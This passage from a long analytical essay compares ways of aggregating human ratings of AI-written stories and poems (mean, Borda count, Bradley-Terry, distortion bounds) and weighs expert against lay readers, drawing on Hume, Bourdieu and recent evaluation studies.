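| ada v. human | 42.0% | yes | −0.82 | yes |
| babbage v. ada | 68.8% | yes | +0.64 | yes |
| curie v. babbage | 63.0% | yes | +0.32 | no |
| davinci v. curie | 57.5% | yes | +0.24 | no |
| human v. davinci | 54.4% | yes | −0.39 | no |

The new method therefore matched all five expectations and the ratings only two. At the more usual 5% level, the new method would match four and the ratings three, because the new method would no longer show a significant preference for the human over ada, and the ratings would no longer show one for davinci over the human. The ratings also put all four models in the expected order, but not all the differences between them were statistically significant.

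The comparison between the two methods was also unequal, because each probability drew on five stories per writer and each rating on one, though a typical study would average ratings of many stories. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that low statistical power can't explain the failures, because they calculated a power close to 1 for every test, assuming effects of the size they observed. That calculation is hard to reconcile with the results, since the observed differences should have been significant in tests with that much power.

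The wording may also have helped the new method. Workers estimated only the chance that the larger model was better. In a second experiment, on images, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked each question both ways and found that some people were more willing to call a system better than to call it worse. They dropped workers whose two answers added up to more than 110%, and after other exclusions, 29 of 60 remained. They applied no such filter to the GPT-3 experiment, where the comparison they expected to be even came out at 54.4%, so the 57.5% for davinci over curie is a small margin.

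It is also unclear whether "larger is better" was a fair standard. It is plausible for these models if it means that larger ones are more coherent, and few readers would prefer ada's muddled stories to davinci's. It is less certain for models of neighbouring sizes, and davinci was also a later version than the other three, so any advantage it had may not have come from its size. More importantly, using this standard meant assuming an answer to the question the ratings were supposed to settle. If readers had liked curie's stories as much as davinci's, a method that correctly showed this would have failed the test.

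The case for expecting a tie between davinci and the human writer is even weaker. It rests on a finding that people could not tell which texts davinci had written, but people may be unable to tell who wrote two stories and still like one better. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had also cut the human stories to the length of the longest machine-written one, so some may have been missing their endings. The lower ratings for the human writer could therefore be accurate.

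So the experiment adds little to the theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on it. The new method also has a limitation, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge. It measures how sure people are of a preference but ignores how much they care. If P and R were systems and all the readers were certain, 60% would answer 100 for P over R and 40% would answer 0. The average would be 60, so P would rank above R however much each group cared.

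### Median, majority and Borda count

Most of the familiar alternatives to the mean also choose P:

| Rule | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | 7.4 | 8.8 | R |
| Mean after stretching | 6 | 5 | 4 | P |
| Median | 10 | 9 | 8 | P |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | P |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | P |

The median is the score of the reader in the middle when all the scores stand in order, and here that reader always belongs to the majority. Under majority rule, P beats Q and R by 60 to 40, and Q beats R by the same margin. The Borda counts here are shares of comparisons won: Q, for instance, wins 40% against P and 60% against R, which averages 0.5. (The Borda counts are exactly a tenth of the stretched means only because Q lies halfway between each group's best and worst.)

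The four rules that choose P would do so whether the minority scored it 0 or 4, although that difference changes the mean. Ignoring the difference is an advantage if the readers' numbers aren't comparable, because it could be misleading, but a flaw if the minority gave P a 0 because they hated the story.

Adding near-copies of a text can change which text wins the Borda count, a problem that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider especially relevant to language models. If the set gains two slightly worse copies of R, which every reader ranks just below the original, R beats both copies every time and its Borda count rises to (0.4 + 0.4 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 0.7. P still beats each rival in 60% of comparisons and stays at 0.6. R now wins, although nobody's opinion of P, Q or R has changed. A model can produce such near-copies by writing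 many versions of the same poem. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to texts with close neighbours, but someone then has to decide when two poems count as close.

### What a Bradley-Terry score adds up

Arena's rankings come from comparisons rather than ratings on a scale, and most reward models also learn from comparisons alone. The usual method fits a Bradley-Terry model to many people's choices as if they all came from one set of strengths. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree, the resulting ranking is the one a Borda count would give.

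P, Q and R show why. Suppose readers always choose the story they scored higher, and they compare each pair equally often. The observed win rates are 60% for P over Q, Q over R and P over R. No set of strengths fits all three rates, because if P beats Q 60% of the time and Q beats R 60% of the time, the model predicts that P will beat R 69% of the time.

The best available fit puts P 47 points above Q and Q 47 points above R on Arena's scale. This predicts that P will beat Q 56.7% of the time and R 63.3% of the time. Both figures are wrong, but they average 60%, which is P's true average. At the best fit, every text's predicted average matches its true average, because if the prediction were too low, raising the text's strength would improve the fit. A stronger text always has a higher predicted average, so ranking texts by strength gives the same order as ranking them by their average share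 of wins, which is the Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate strength for each text, but a real reward model computes its scores from features that texts share. This can break even the most basic guarantee, that a poem every rater prefers to another will rank above it. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that training can fail in this way when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

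The effect on texts that divide readers depends on what else is in the set. Suppose that, in a set of ten poems, one is ranked first by half the readers and last by the other half, so it wins 50% of its comparisons. Another is ranked third by everybody and wins seven out of nine, or 78%. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count therefore favours texts that are widely acceptable, and they cite the old complaint that it rewards blandness. But P also divides its readers, and it wins because those who dislike it can only rank it last of three, and the count doesn't record how far below the others they would have placed it.

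Siththaranjan and colleagues make this precise using the Borda count, which is a text's average percentile in the readers' own rankings. If a reader finds most texts middling and a few wonderful or terrible, the wonderful ones are only slightly higher in percentile than the merely good ones, so strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in a mean. In their example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on customers' comparisons. Most customers come from wealthy families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave it out, which hardly affects the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

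More comparisons would not fix this. Suppose the minority had scored P, Q and R at 8, 9 and 10 instead of 0, 5 and 10. They would have made the same choice in every comparison, but the means would be 9.2, 9.0 and 8.8, and P would now win on the mean as well. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot reveal which text has the highest mean utility.

The two rankings agree under some conditions, such as when readers' departures from the mean are independent from text to text and have the same distribution for every text. The original example doesn't meet this condition, because ratings are 4 points above or 6 points below the mean for P, but only 0.8 below or 1.2 above it for R. The rankings are most likely to disagree when some texts divide readers much more than others do.

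### How much satisfaction a vote can lose

Readers' choices are not perfectly consistent, and the inconsistency gives some information about how strong their preferences are. Someone who slightly prefers P to R will sometimes choose R, while someone who hates P will almost never choose it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) model this in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Each reader has a utility u between 0 and 1 for each text and chooses text x over text y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). A higher β means more consistent choices.

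Dividing the scores for P, Q and R by 10 gives utilities of this kind. With β at 5, a majority reader chooses P over R 73% of the time, and a minority reader chooses R over P 99% of the time. In the pooled votes, R beats P by 56 to 44 and wins the Borda count, which agrees with the mean. With β at 20, the majority chooses P over R 98% of the time, so P beats R by 59 to 41 and wins the Borda count. Votes therefore carry less information about how strongly readers prefer a text when readers choose the one they prefer more reliably.

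In between, the votes can form a circle. At a β of 10, readers as a group prefer P to R (53%), R to Q (56%) and Q to P (56%). A single score per text cannot represent this, because P's score would have to be both above and below Q's. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that this limits what better reward models can achieve. A model that distinguishes texts more finely loses less information about readers' preferences, but it also exposes more of these circles.

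Gölz and colleagues measure the loss in average utility by distortion, which is the highest average utility available divided by the average utility of the text that the rule selects, in the worst case over all possible groups of readers. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always achieves the highest average utility available. With β at 20, the Borda count selects P, which has an average utility of 0.6, although R has 0.88, so the ratio for this group is 1.47.

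They prove that no rule can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) if each reader makes only one comparison, no matter how many readers there are. For the Borda count, they prove that distortion is never more than the square of that figure. The table applies both formulas:

| β | Chance of choosing a text that is 0.2 better | Best guarantee any rule can give | Upper limit for the Borda count |
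|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 88% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case is when a small group loves a poem that everyone else likes slightly less than the others. Suppose β is 10, and about one reader in six gets a utility of 1 from a certain poem and 0 from all the others. The remaining readers get 0 from that poem and 0.04 from each of the others. The enthusiasts nearly always vote for their poem, and everyone else votes against it slightly more often than not, so every comparison ends in a tie. But the poem's average utility is 0.165, nearly five times the others' 0.033.

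Nash learning from human feedback does reach the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of texts that no other mixture would beat in a vote, instead of giving each text a single score. This improves the worst case, but it doesn't help with P, Q and R when β is 20, because P beats both Q and R and so makes up the whole mixture.

Gölz and colleagues apply their results to Chatbot Arena, whose top-ranked model could in principle give users much less value on average than a lower-ranked one. They also warn that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. For some ways of choosing which pairs of models to compare, they prove that the loss in average value has no upper limit.

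Their worst result for the standard method concerns training, where developers usually keep a model close to its starting version to preserve its ability to write. Gölz and colleagues constructed a case with a poem C that most readers love, a poem A that they like slightly, and a poem B that only a tiny minority likes. Readers mostly compared A and B with C, and hardly ever with each other. B's few devoted fans chose it over C often enough that B beat C slightly more often than A did, so B received a higher score than A. The starting model almost never wrote anything like C, and training could not move it that far, so it learned to write B. In cases like this, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

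Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, replied that this growth is not inherent in the method. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They attribute it to a mismatch between the texts that readers compared and the texts that the starting model writes. They analysed a version of training that limits how extreme the learned scores can be, and assumed an upper bound, B, on the logarithm of how much more common a text can be in one of these collections than in the other. In a representative case, distortion then grows roughly in proportion to β times B. If the two collections match, it grows in proportion to β alone, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

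The two papers are compatible. The reply withdraws the exponential loss in ordinary conditions but leaves the loss that grows with β, because that loss comes from the votes themselves. This is more reassuring when the texts readers compare resemble what the system writes. A developer who asks readers to compare the model's own drafts should be fairly safe, but one who uses a reward model trained on human stories from Reddit, like those in LitBench, to train a system with a very different style has less reason for confidence.

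Both papers also assume that one reader's utility of 0.8 is comparable with another's, which is close to the assumption that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reject for stories. If the majority gave R an 8 only out of politeness and its true value to them was 0, the figure of 1.47 measures a loss from choosing P that never occurred. The papers also use the same β for everyone, so they count a reader who chooses almost at random as having weak preferences, even if that reader is just inattentive.

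Actual losses may be far smaller than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then used held-back ratings to measure how satisfied different groups would be with the result. For the group that fared worst under Nash learning, the best single choice would have been 1.28 times as good. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this ratio to 1.08. The study has only four options and simulated votes, but it does concern taste, and 1.28 is far below a factor of five.

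### What averaging has in its favour

Of the rules compared, only the mean takes into account how strongly the minority hates P. If the scores are even roughly comparable, R is a good choice, because nobody scored it below 8, while four in ten readers gave P a zero. A mean would also give the better answer in the Pell Grant example, which has the same structure. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that taking strong feelings into account can also be dangerous, because it gives more power to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

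In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published a classic argument for adding up utilities. Suppose each person's preferences, and the group's, obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Stretching the majority's scores multiplies their weight by five, so Harsanyi's argument supports some average of the readers' utilities but doesn't settle the choice between R and P. Not everyone would accept its premises either, since the mean treats a story that everyone scores 2 as equal to one that half the readers score 3 and half score 1, and a rule that protects the worst-off group would not.

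Changing the other stories in the set would also leave R's mean at 8.8, but could change its Borda count and its stretched score. Means are therefore easier to carry over from one study to another, provided that raters don't adjust their scores to the surrounding texts, which they may well do.

Exaggeration is a risk under either rule. If the majority guessed that R would win, they could report 10, 5 and 0 instead of 10, 9 and 8, and P would have the highest mean. Under a Borda count, voters can push a strong rival to the bottom of their rankings. A crowd worker rating forty anonymous poems has little reason to do either, but a company with a model on a public leaderboard has more reason to.

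For many evaluations, the choice of rule will hardly matter. Khashabi and colleagues found little difference between means and majority votes in their question-answering study, and the same should hold for poems when readers broadly agree or when one system is plainly incoherent. The rules give different results when systems are close and readers disagree, as is increasingly the case at the top of creative-writing leaderboards.

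Ratings have a practical advantage even for researchers who distrust the mean. Anyone with the individual scores for P, Q and R can work out the median, the majority winner and the Borda count, and can see that the mean gives a different result. Someone with only the vote totals from the comparisons can't work out the mean, because the minority's scores of 0, 5 and 10 would produce the same votes as much milder scores of 8, 9 and 10.

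## Whether some readers' judgement should count for more

All the rules that ranked P, Q and R counted every reader equally. But suppose the 40% who loved R and hated P had spent years editing short stories, while the other 60% rarely read any. If an evaluator counted each editor twice, the editors would outvote the rest by 80 to 60, and R would beat P under majority rule as well as on the mean. Whether that would be an improvement depends on whether experience makes people better judges of stories or just gives them different tastes.

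### Hume's true judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), began with two beliefs that many people hold at once. One is that taste can't be wrong, because a feeling doesn't refer to anything outside itself. The other is that some preferences are absurd. To Hume, rating the minor poet John Ogilby as highly as Milton was like saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He reconciled the two beliefs by arguing that beauty lies in readers' feelings but that some readers are better judges than others.

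Hume says a true judge has good sense, a delicate taste, practice in the art, experience of comparing many works, and no prejudice. He takes the joint verdict of such judges as the standard of taste. He explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine and call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Each man had noticed only one of the two flavours, which is one reason to want a joint verdict.

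Few rating studies would meet Hume's conditions. He thought a critic should read a work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and confused, and because florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. A crowd worker who reads forty poems once each may rate that kind of beauty highly. Studies come closer to meeting his condition that a critic be free of prejudice, because hiding the author's identity removes one source of it.

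Hume also admits two sources of disagreement in which neither side is at fault. One is temperament, which changes with age. A reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. The other is the customs of the reader's time and country. No standard can settle these disagreements. So an evaluator who wants to give the editors extra weight on Hume's grounds has to show that the other readers missed something in P, such as a cliché or a hole in the plot, and not just that the editors prefer sad stories.

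### Recognising a good judge

The standard objection to Hume is that his account is circular, because he identifies good works as those that good critics approve, and good critics as those who approve good works. Windsor (2023) reviews several replies in *Not Circular*.

Peter Kivy argued in 1967 that only practice and comparison depend on knowing which works are good. Good sense and freedom from prejudice show in other areas of life, and he thought delicacy of taste could be inferred from a person's general emotional sensitivity. Windsor agrees about good sense and freedom from prejudice but not about delicacy, since someone who is easily moved by events may still miss the fine points of a poem. Jeffrey Wieand pointed out that true judges could exist even if nobody could identify them. That may be so, but it doesn't help anyone recruiting a panel. James Noxon defended the circle as accurate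 history, because connoisseurs preserve fine works and earn their reputations by appreciating them. Windsor objects that this explains how critics gain authority without showing that they deserve it.

Windsor's own reply relies on the test of time. Some works, such as Homer's, have pleased readers in many countries and centuries, and we can recognise this without first identifying the best critics. People can study such works to find rough rules about what pleases and what spoils the effect. Someone who spots merits and faults that others miss, and that the rules confirm, shows delicacy and can then be trusted to judge works that no rule covers.

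This removes the circularity, but the test of time is not very reliable. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century to the early twentieth, and Windsor notes that Hume's list of lasting works reflects a Western classical education. Hume also has to explain why his five qualities make someone a better critic. He says everybody agrees that they do, but Windsor doubts that there is such agreement. Windsor suggests allowing several "worlds" of taste, each with its own lasting works and good critics. The best judge of a ghazal would then be someone who knows that tradition well.

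Windsor's method doesn't require a poem to have passed the test, which no poem by a current model has had time to do. Researchers could give prospective raters older texts with known faults, such as a draft stanza that the poet later repaired, and recruit those who find the faults. This would measure what people notice, but not whether they enjoy the right things. Two raters who both notice a sentimental ending may still disagree about whether it spoils the poem.

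The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes a dispute over whether Hume's true judges are ideal critics, who never disagree, or real ones, whose temperaments sometimes lead them to different verdicts. Evaluators can hire only real critics, so even a carefully recruited panel might not agree.

### Expert agreement as a definition

Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique, introduced in 1982, lets psychologists judge creativity without deciding what makes a critic good. It defines a work as creative to the extent that people familiar with the field independently agree that it is. These judges apply their own idea of creativity and compare the works with one another instead of with an outside ideal. Researchers don't teach them what to look for, so the technique would rule out rubric training like that in *Beyond Correctness*.

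In a 2008 study by Kaufman and colleagues, ten poets used this technique to rate 205 poems. The researchers also had 106 non-experts rate the same poems. The non-experts agreed with one another much less than the poets did, and their ratings did not match the poets'. If creativity is whatever experts agree on, the non-experts judged it poorly. But that conclusion follows from the definition, which a person who doubts the poets' authority has no reason to accept.

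The technique also doesn't solve the problem of recruitment. Researchers can check familiarity with a field more easily than delicacy, by asking for a degree or a publication, but familiarity is less of a guarantee of good judgement. Experts who took the same courses may agree because they learned the same preferences.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, start from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's related idea that the value of a creative work is whatever the people in its field decide. They collected 317 million real-world judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including fiction and humour. The judgements came from gatekeepers who accept or reject work, editors and juries who pick the best, and public votes. They then measured how well written criteria could predict each group's preferences, compared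 with a model trained directly on the texts and the choices.

In fiction, humour and academic peer review, written criteria captured 61% to 85% of the predictable part of readers' preferences. Across all the fields, they worked best for the choices of editors and juries and worst for public votes. So a rubric may favour expert taste even when ordinary readers fill it in, because it leaves out more of what they like than of what experts like.

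### The case for equal votes

Jeremy Bentham wrote in *The Rationale of Reward* (1825) that push-pin, a children's game, is as valuable as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. By this standard, a story's value lies in the pleasure it gives readers, and each reader is the authority on their own enjoyment. An expert may know better than a reader whether the plot is original, but not whether the reader was bored. If the score is supposed to predict what people will like when they ask a chatbot for a story, it should be based on those people's ratings.

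John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that only people who know two pleasures can compare them. This favours experts, who have usually read plenty of simple stories, while many other readers have little experience of difficult ones. But Hume observed that great inferiority gives pain to a person used to the best, which weakens Mill's argument. Experts may no longer be able to enjoy a plain story as a newcomer does, and if so, their low rating is a poor guide to its worth to the newcomer.

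Equal counting also spares the evaluator from deciding who is an expert, but someone still has to decide where to recruit readers. On Arena, for example, each visitor who votes gets one vote per comparison, but the results leave out the judgement of people who never visit.

### Five datasets and two clusters

These arguments would matter little if experts and lay readers mostly agreed. The broadest attempt to find out how they differ is by Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*. They reanalysed five earlier datasets, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers in total:

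| Texts | Human writers | AI writers | Readers | How often readers preferred the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 film synopses | Contributors to film databases | A small fine-tuned model | 68 business students | 57.59% |
| 1,056 short stories | Amateurs answering story prompts | Ten older story generators | 10 crowd workers | Human stories scored higher on every criterion |
| 65 pterodactyl stories | Five writers | Twelve language models | 10 creative-writing students | 22.95% |
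| 180 imaginary film synopses | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 6 literary experts | 13.12% |
| 48 short stories | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 7 critics and writers | 2.16% |

Marco and colleagues added up each reader's marks for each text, then rescaled each reader's totals so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. They described each text by 17 features that a program can measure, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, swings in mood and how easily a language model could predict the words.

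Next, they built a separate model of each reader's preferences. They trained a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, on pairs of texts that the reader had scored differently. The forest learned to predict the preferred text from the differences in the texts' features. They then made a profile of each reader from how much each feature contributed to the predictions, and used an algorithm to sort the profiles into two clusters.

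Most of the business students and crowd workers fell into one cluster, where sentence structure, vocabulary and readability had the heaviest weights. Most of the experts fell into the other, where variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and mood mattered more. The creative-writing students were split between the two. Predictability had about the same weight in both clusters. The algorithm had no information about who was an expert, so Marco and colleagues conclude that the two groups value different things.

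The groups are hard to compare because they also read different things. The experts compared professional authors with chatbots, while the business students and crowd workers compared amateurs with weaker, mostly older systems. The drop from 57.59% to 2.16% could come from the readers, from the gap between a database synopsis and a *New Yorker* story, or from both. The crowd workers were lay readers too, and they rated the human stories higher. The 22.95% pools twelve models, so it also depends on which models were included. GPT-4 alone scored above the human writers on most criteria.

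The clusters have the same weakness. Pron's synopses score 0.05 for average mood and GPT-4's score 0.78, where higher is more cheerful. Mood will therefore be very useful for a forest trained to predict the choices of a critic who always picks Pron, even if the critic chose him for his irony, which none of the 17 features measures. A business student who preferred Pron in the same pairs would get much the same profile. So the clusters may partly reflect differences between the two sets of texts.

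A smaller problem is that some of the business students saw labels naming a human or an AI as the author, and some of those labels were false. Marco and colleagues report this in their summary of the study, although they describe all five datasets as blind. If the 57.59% includes those ratings, it isn't purely a judgement of the writing.

### When both groups read the same texts

The best-known study of lay readers, reported by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in 2024, had no expert group. Its readers rated poems by ChatGPT above poems by famous poets, including Shakespeare. In the title of an essay responding to the study, the computer scientist Ernest Davis called ChatGPT's poetry incompetent and banal. He and the readers could both be right, since a poem that one critic finds banal may be easier to enjoy on a first reading than a Shakespeare sonnet.

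*Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of very short stories in Spanish, used both experts and literature enthusiasts and found that the two groups' assessments differed significantly. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a much larger comparison. The researchers asked 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs), to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same task, first with only a prompt and examples. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of these authors, one model per author.

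The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. For writing quality, the odds ratio under prompting was 0.13 among the MFA readers and 1.82 among the general readers, where values below 1 favour the human. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the first figure as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing, which makes it sound larger than it is. The ratio divides the AI excerpts' odds of winning by the human excerpts' odds in the same contests, so it counts each win twice. An AI excerpt that wins 26.5% of the time has odds of 0.36, its human rival has odds of 2.77, and 0.36 divided by 2.77 is 0.13. The table converts all the ratios into plain percentages and adds each group's agreement (kappa):

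| Question and type of AI | MFA readers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Kappa, MFA | Kappa, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Style, prompted | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Style, fine-tuned | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

With prompted models, expert and general readers disagreed about whether the AI or the human writers were better. Both groups read the same type of text, so the disagreement must come mainly from the readers. With fine-tuned models, both groups preferred the AI, general readers by a wider margin. Expertise therefore made a large difference to how readers judged the usual chatbot style, and a smaller one when the AI wrote more like a particular novelist.

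In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found that the 28 writers and 131 lay judges also gave different reasons for their preferences. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. This fits Hume's picture of experts noticing more, but people who have studied writing also have more practice in explaining a preference, whatever caused it.

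The MFA readers seem to have noticed signs that a chatbot wrote the text. The detection program Pangram identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted excerpts, the more confident the program was, the less the MFA readers liked the text, a pattern that was much weaker among the general readers. Clichés and similar habits explained about 16% of the effect among the MFA readers. These readers may have been detecting real flaws in the writing, or they may have recognised a machine's work and marked it down for that, which Hume would call prejudice. The fine-tuning result doesn't separate these explanations, because fine-tuning removed both the clichés and the clues to authorship.

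After the experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers about learning that an excerpt they had preferred was AI-generated. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some began to question their criteria, or to value writing for the process and intention behind it. If an expert's standard changes when they learn who wrote a text, an evaluator has to choose between the blind judgement and the revised one.

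The general readers' low agreement is not a reason to ignore them. If we treat kappa as a rough measure of a single rater's reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the pooled choices of eight general readers would be about as reproducible as those of one MFA reader. Adding more general readers would make their pooled choices more reproducible, but it would not make those choices match the MFA readers'.

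This is still not a pure test of expertise. The MFA readers had also written the human excerpts, so although none of them judged their own work, they were judging their peers' work. All of them lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35 years old. Older experts, or experts living elsewhere, might have sided with the general readers.

### Experts against experts

Giving experts more weight produces a stable standard only if they agree. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers studied passages from the *New Yorker* and from language models, and marked whether selected expressions were novel, made sense and suited the context. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions. At least one writer judged that GPT-5's description of someone praying "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" did not.

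Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for novelty, which looks like strong agreement. However, their version of kappa assumes that two writers would agree half the time by chance. The writers called only 7% of expressions novel, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 87% of the time. A kappa of 0.78 in their version means that the writers agreed on about 89%. Ordinary kappa would then be only about 0.15. (Saakyan and colleagues avoided ordinary kappa because it tends to be low when one answer is rare, so the truth may lie in between.)

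Their results for creativity suggest the same. About three professional writers rated each of the expressions with the rarest word sequences. About 9% of the ratings were "creative", but about 21% of the expressions got at least one such rating. That second figure would have been about 9% if the writers had agreed perfectly, and about 23% if they had labelled at random. So the writers agreed that most of these expressions were not creative, but hardly agreed on which ones were.

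The MFA readers choosing between whole excerpts agreed more, while the three comedians who rated jokes for originality in 2026 agreed less, with a kappa of 0.19. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.41 for the average of three such comedians' ratings. An evaluator who replaces a large lay panel with three experts may therefore get a score that is less stable as well as different.

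Experts may also be unable to say what their standards are. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model reproduce the scores nine experts gave to business proposals. Before it was adapted to individual experts, the model gave the same score as one expert 34% of the time and as another 2% of the time, which suggests that the experts scored very differently. The researchers then adapted it to each expert, using either the person's background alone or the background plus their stated criteria. Adding the criteria made the match worse for seven of the nine experts.

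This evidence is indirect. The model may have used the criteria badly, the experts wrote them down after they had finished scoring, and business proposals are very different from poems. But if poetry critics are like these experts, other people would not reproduce the critics' judgement by applying a rubric of their criteria.

### Choosing a panel

The MFA and general readers' verdicts on the prompted models show that the winner can depend on who is recruited. If all 544 readers had one vote each on a typical pair, the AI excerpt would win with about 56% of the vote, because general readers make up 95% of the total. If each group counted for half, the human excerpt would win with 58%. The winner changes when the MFA group's share of the weight passes about 24%. No statistical test can determine whether that share should be 5% or 50%. For the fine-tuned models, the weighting doesn't change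 the winner, because both groups preferred the AI.

An evaluator who reports only the pooled rating of ordinary readers and experts has still given each group a weight, usually set by how many of each the recruitment budget allowed. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* recommends using both groups, since ordinary readers can show whether a text is accessible and moving, while experts can place it in a literary tradition. This is sensible as long as the two groups' results are kept separate, but combining them into a single score again requires deciding how much each group should count.

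Some evaluators decide which texts are creative before any reader is involved. To test creativity metrics, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, labelled 150 human-written narratives creative and 150 AI-written ones uncreative, because earlier research had found the AI plots less varied and worse paced. When people compared random pairs from this and two other datasets, they agreed with the labels 73% of the time. Because metrics are scored against the labels, a metric would score lower if its rating of a plot matched the minority's judgement.

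An evaluator who chooses experts has to claim that other readers are missing something. Hume says that many people who barely perceive a beauty on their own can enjoy it once somebody points it out, which suggests a way to test that claim. Researchers could ask general readers to choose between two stories, show them the experts' comments, and ask them to choose again a week later without the comments. Readers who now sided with the experts might have learned to see more, or they might just be deferring to authority. To help tell which, researchers could give a second group equally confident comments in favour of the other story. If those comments changed as many minds, the case for relying on the experts would be much weaker.

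An evaluator who chooses general readers is also claiming that the score should measure enjoyment on one quick reading. That is reasonable for a bedtime story that nobody will read twice, but less so for a poem meant to last. The 516 general readers were college-educated people who take paid surveys, so weighting their ratings equally doesn't make the average representative of the public. If Pierre Bourdieu was right that taste follows social class, leaving out readers without degrees may have changed the result as much as adding the 28 writers did.

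## Whether combined ratings encode a cultural hierarchy

In the 1960s, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu began surveying who liked which books, pictures and music. He reported in *Distinction* (1984) that people's preferences depended mainly on how much education they had, and secondly on the family they came from. He also noticed that people who like the arts and genres that society ranks higher tend to have a higher social position.

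Working-class audiences, in his account, expect art to connect with life. They want a plot that draws them in and dislike experiments that keep them at a distance. Educated audiences pay more attention to form and compare a work with others they know. If two readers want a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, one might hope to recognise the grandmother, while the other might hope the poet will do something new with the line breaks.

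When two readers prefer different kinds of poem, neither is making a mistake. If 70% of people agree with the first reader, the kind that reader prefers is more popular, but popularity alone doesn't create a hierarchy of taste. A hierarchy exists if people treat preferring the second kind as better taste because of who prefers it. The highest-ranked tastes usually belong to a minority, since liking what everybody likes can't set anyone apart.

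A hierarchy of taste can exist even if people with highbrow taste also like lowbrow work. In *Changing Highbrow Taste* (1996), Peterson and Kern compared US surveys of musical taste from 1982 and 1992. They called people highbrow if they liked both classical music and opera and named one of these as their favourite. Highbrows liked an average of 1.74 of the five genres classed as lowbrow (country, bluegrass, gospel, rock and blues) in 1982 and 2.23 in 1992. The average for everyone else rose from 1.80 to 2.07. Only 10 highbrows in the first survey and 3 in the second liked no middlebrow or lowbrow music.

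Peterson and Kern call the new type of highbrow an omnivore, someone who is open to everything but doesn't like everything. Omnivores may still set themselves apart by how they listen. A fan of country music identifies with it, whereas an omnivore appreciates it with some knowledge of its history and great performers. A metric could therefore include rap lyrics and fan fiction and still encode a hierarchy, if it gives high scores only for what an educated reader would admire in them.

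### The argument and its missing premise

The charge against combined ratings goes like this:

1. Evaluators recruit and train panels according to particular norms of good writing.
2. Consensus filters, which drop items or raters that show too much disagreement, remove what divides readers.
3. Researchers and developers use the resulting score as if it held for everyone.
4. Therefore, the score ranks one group's taste above others'.

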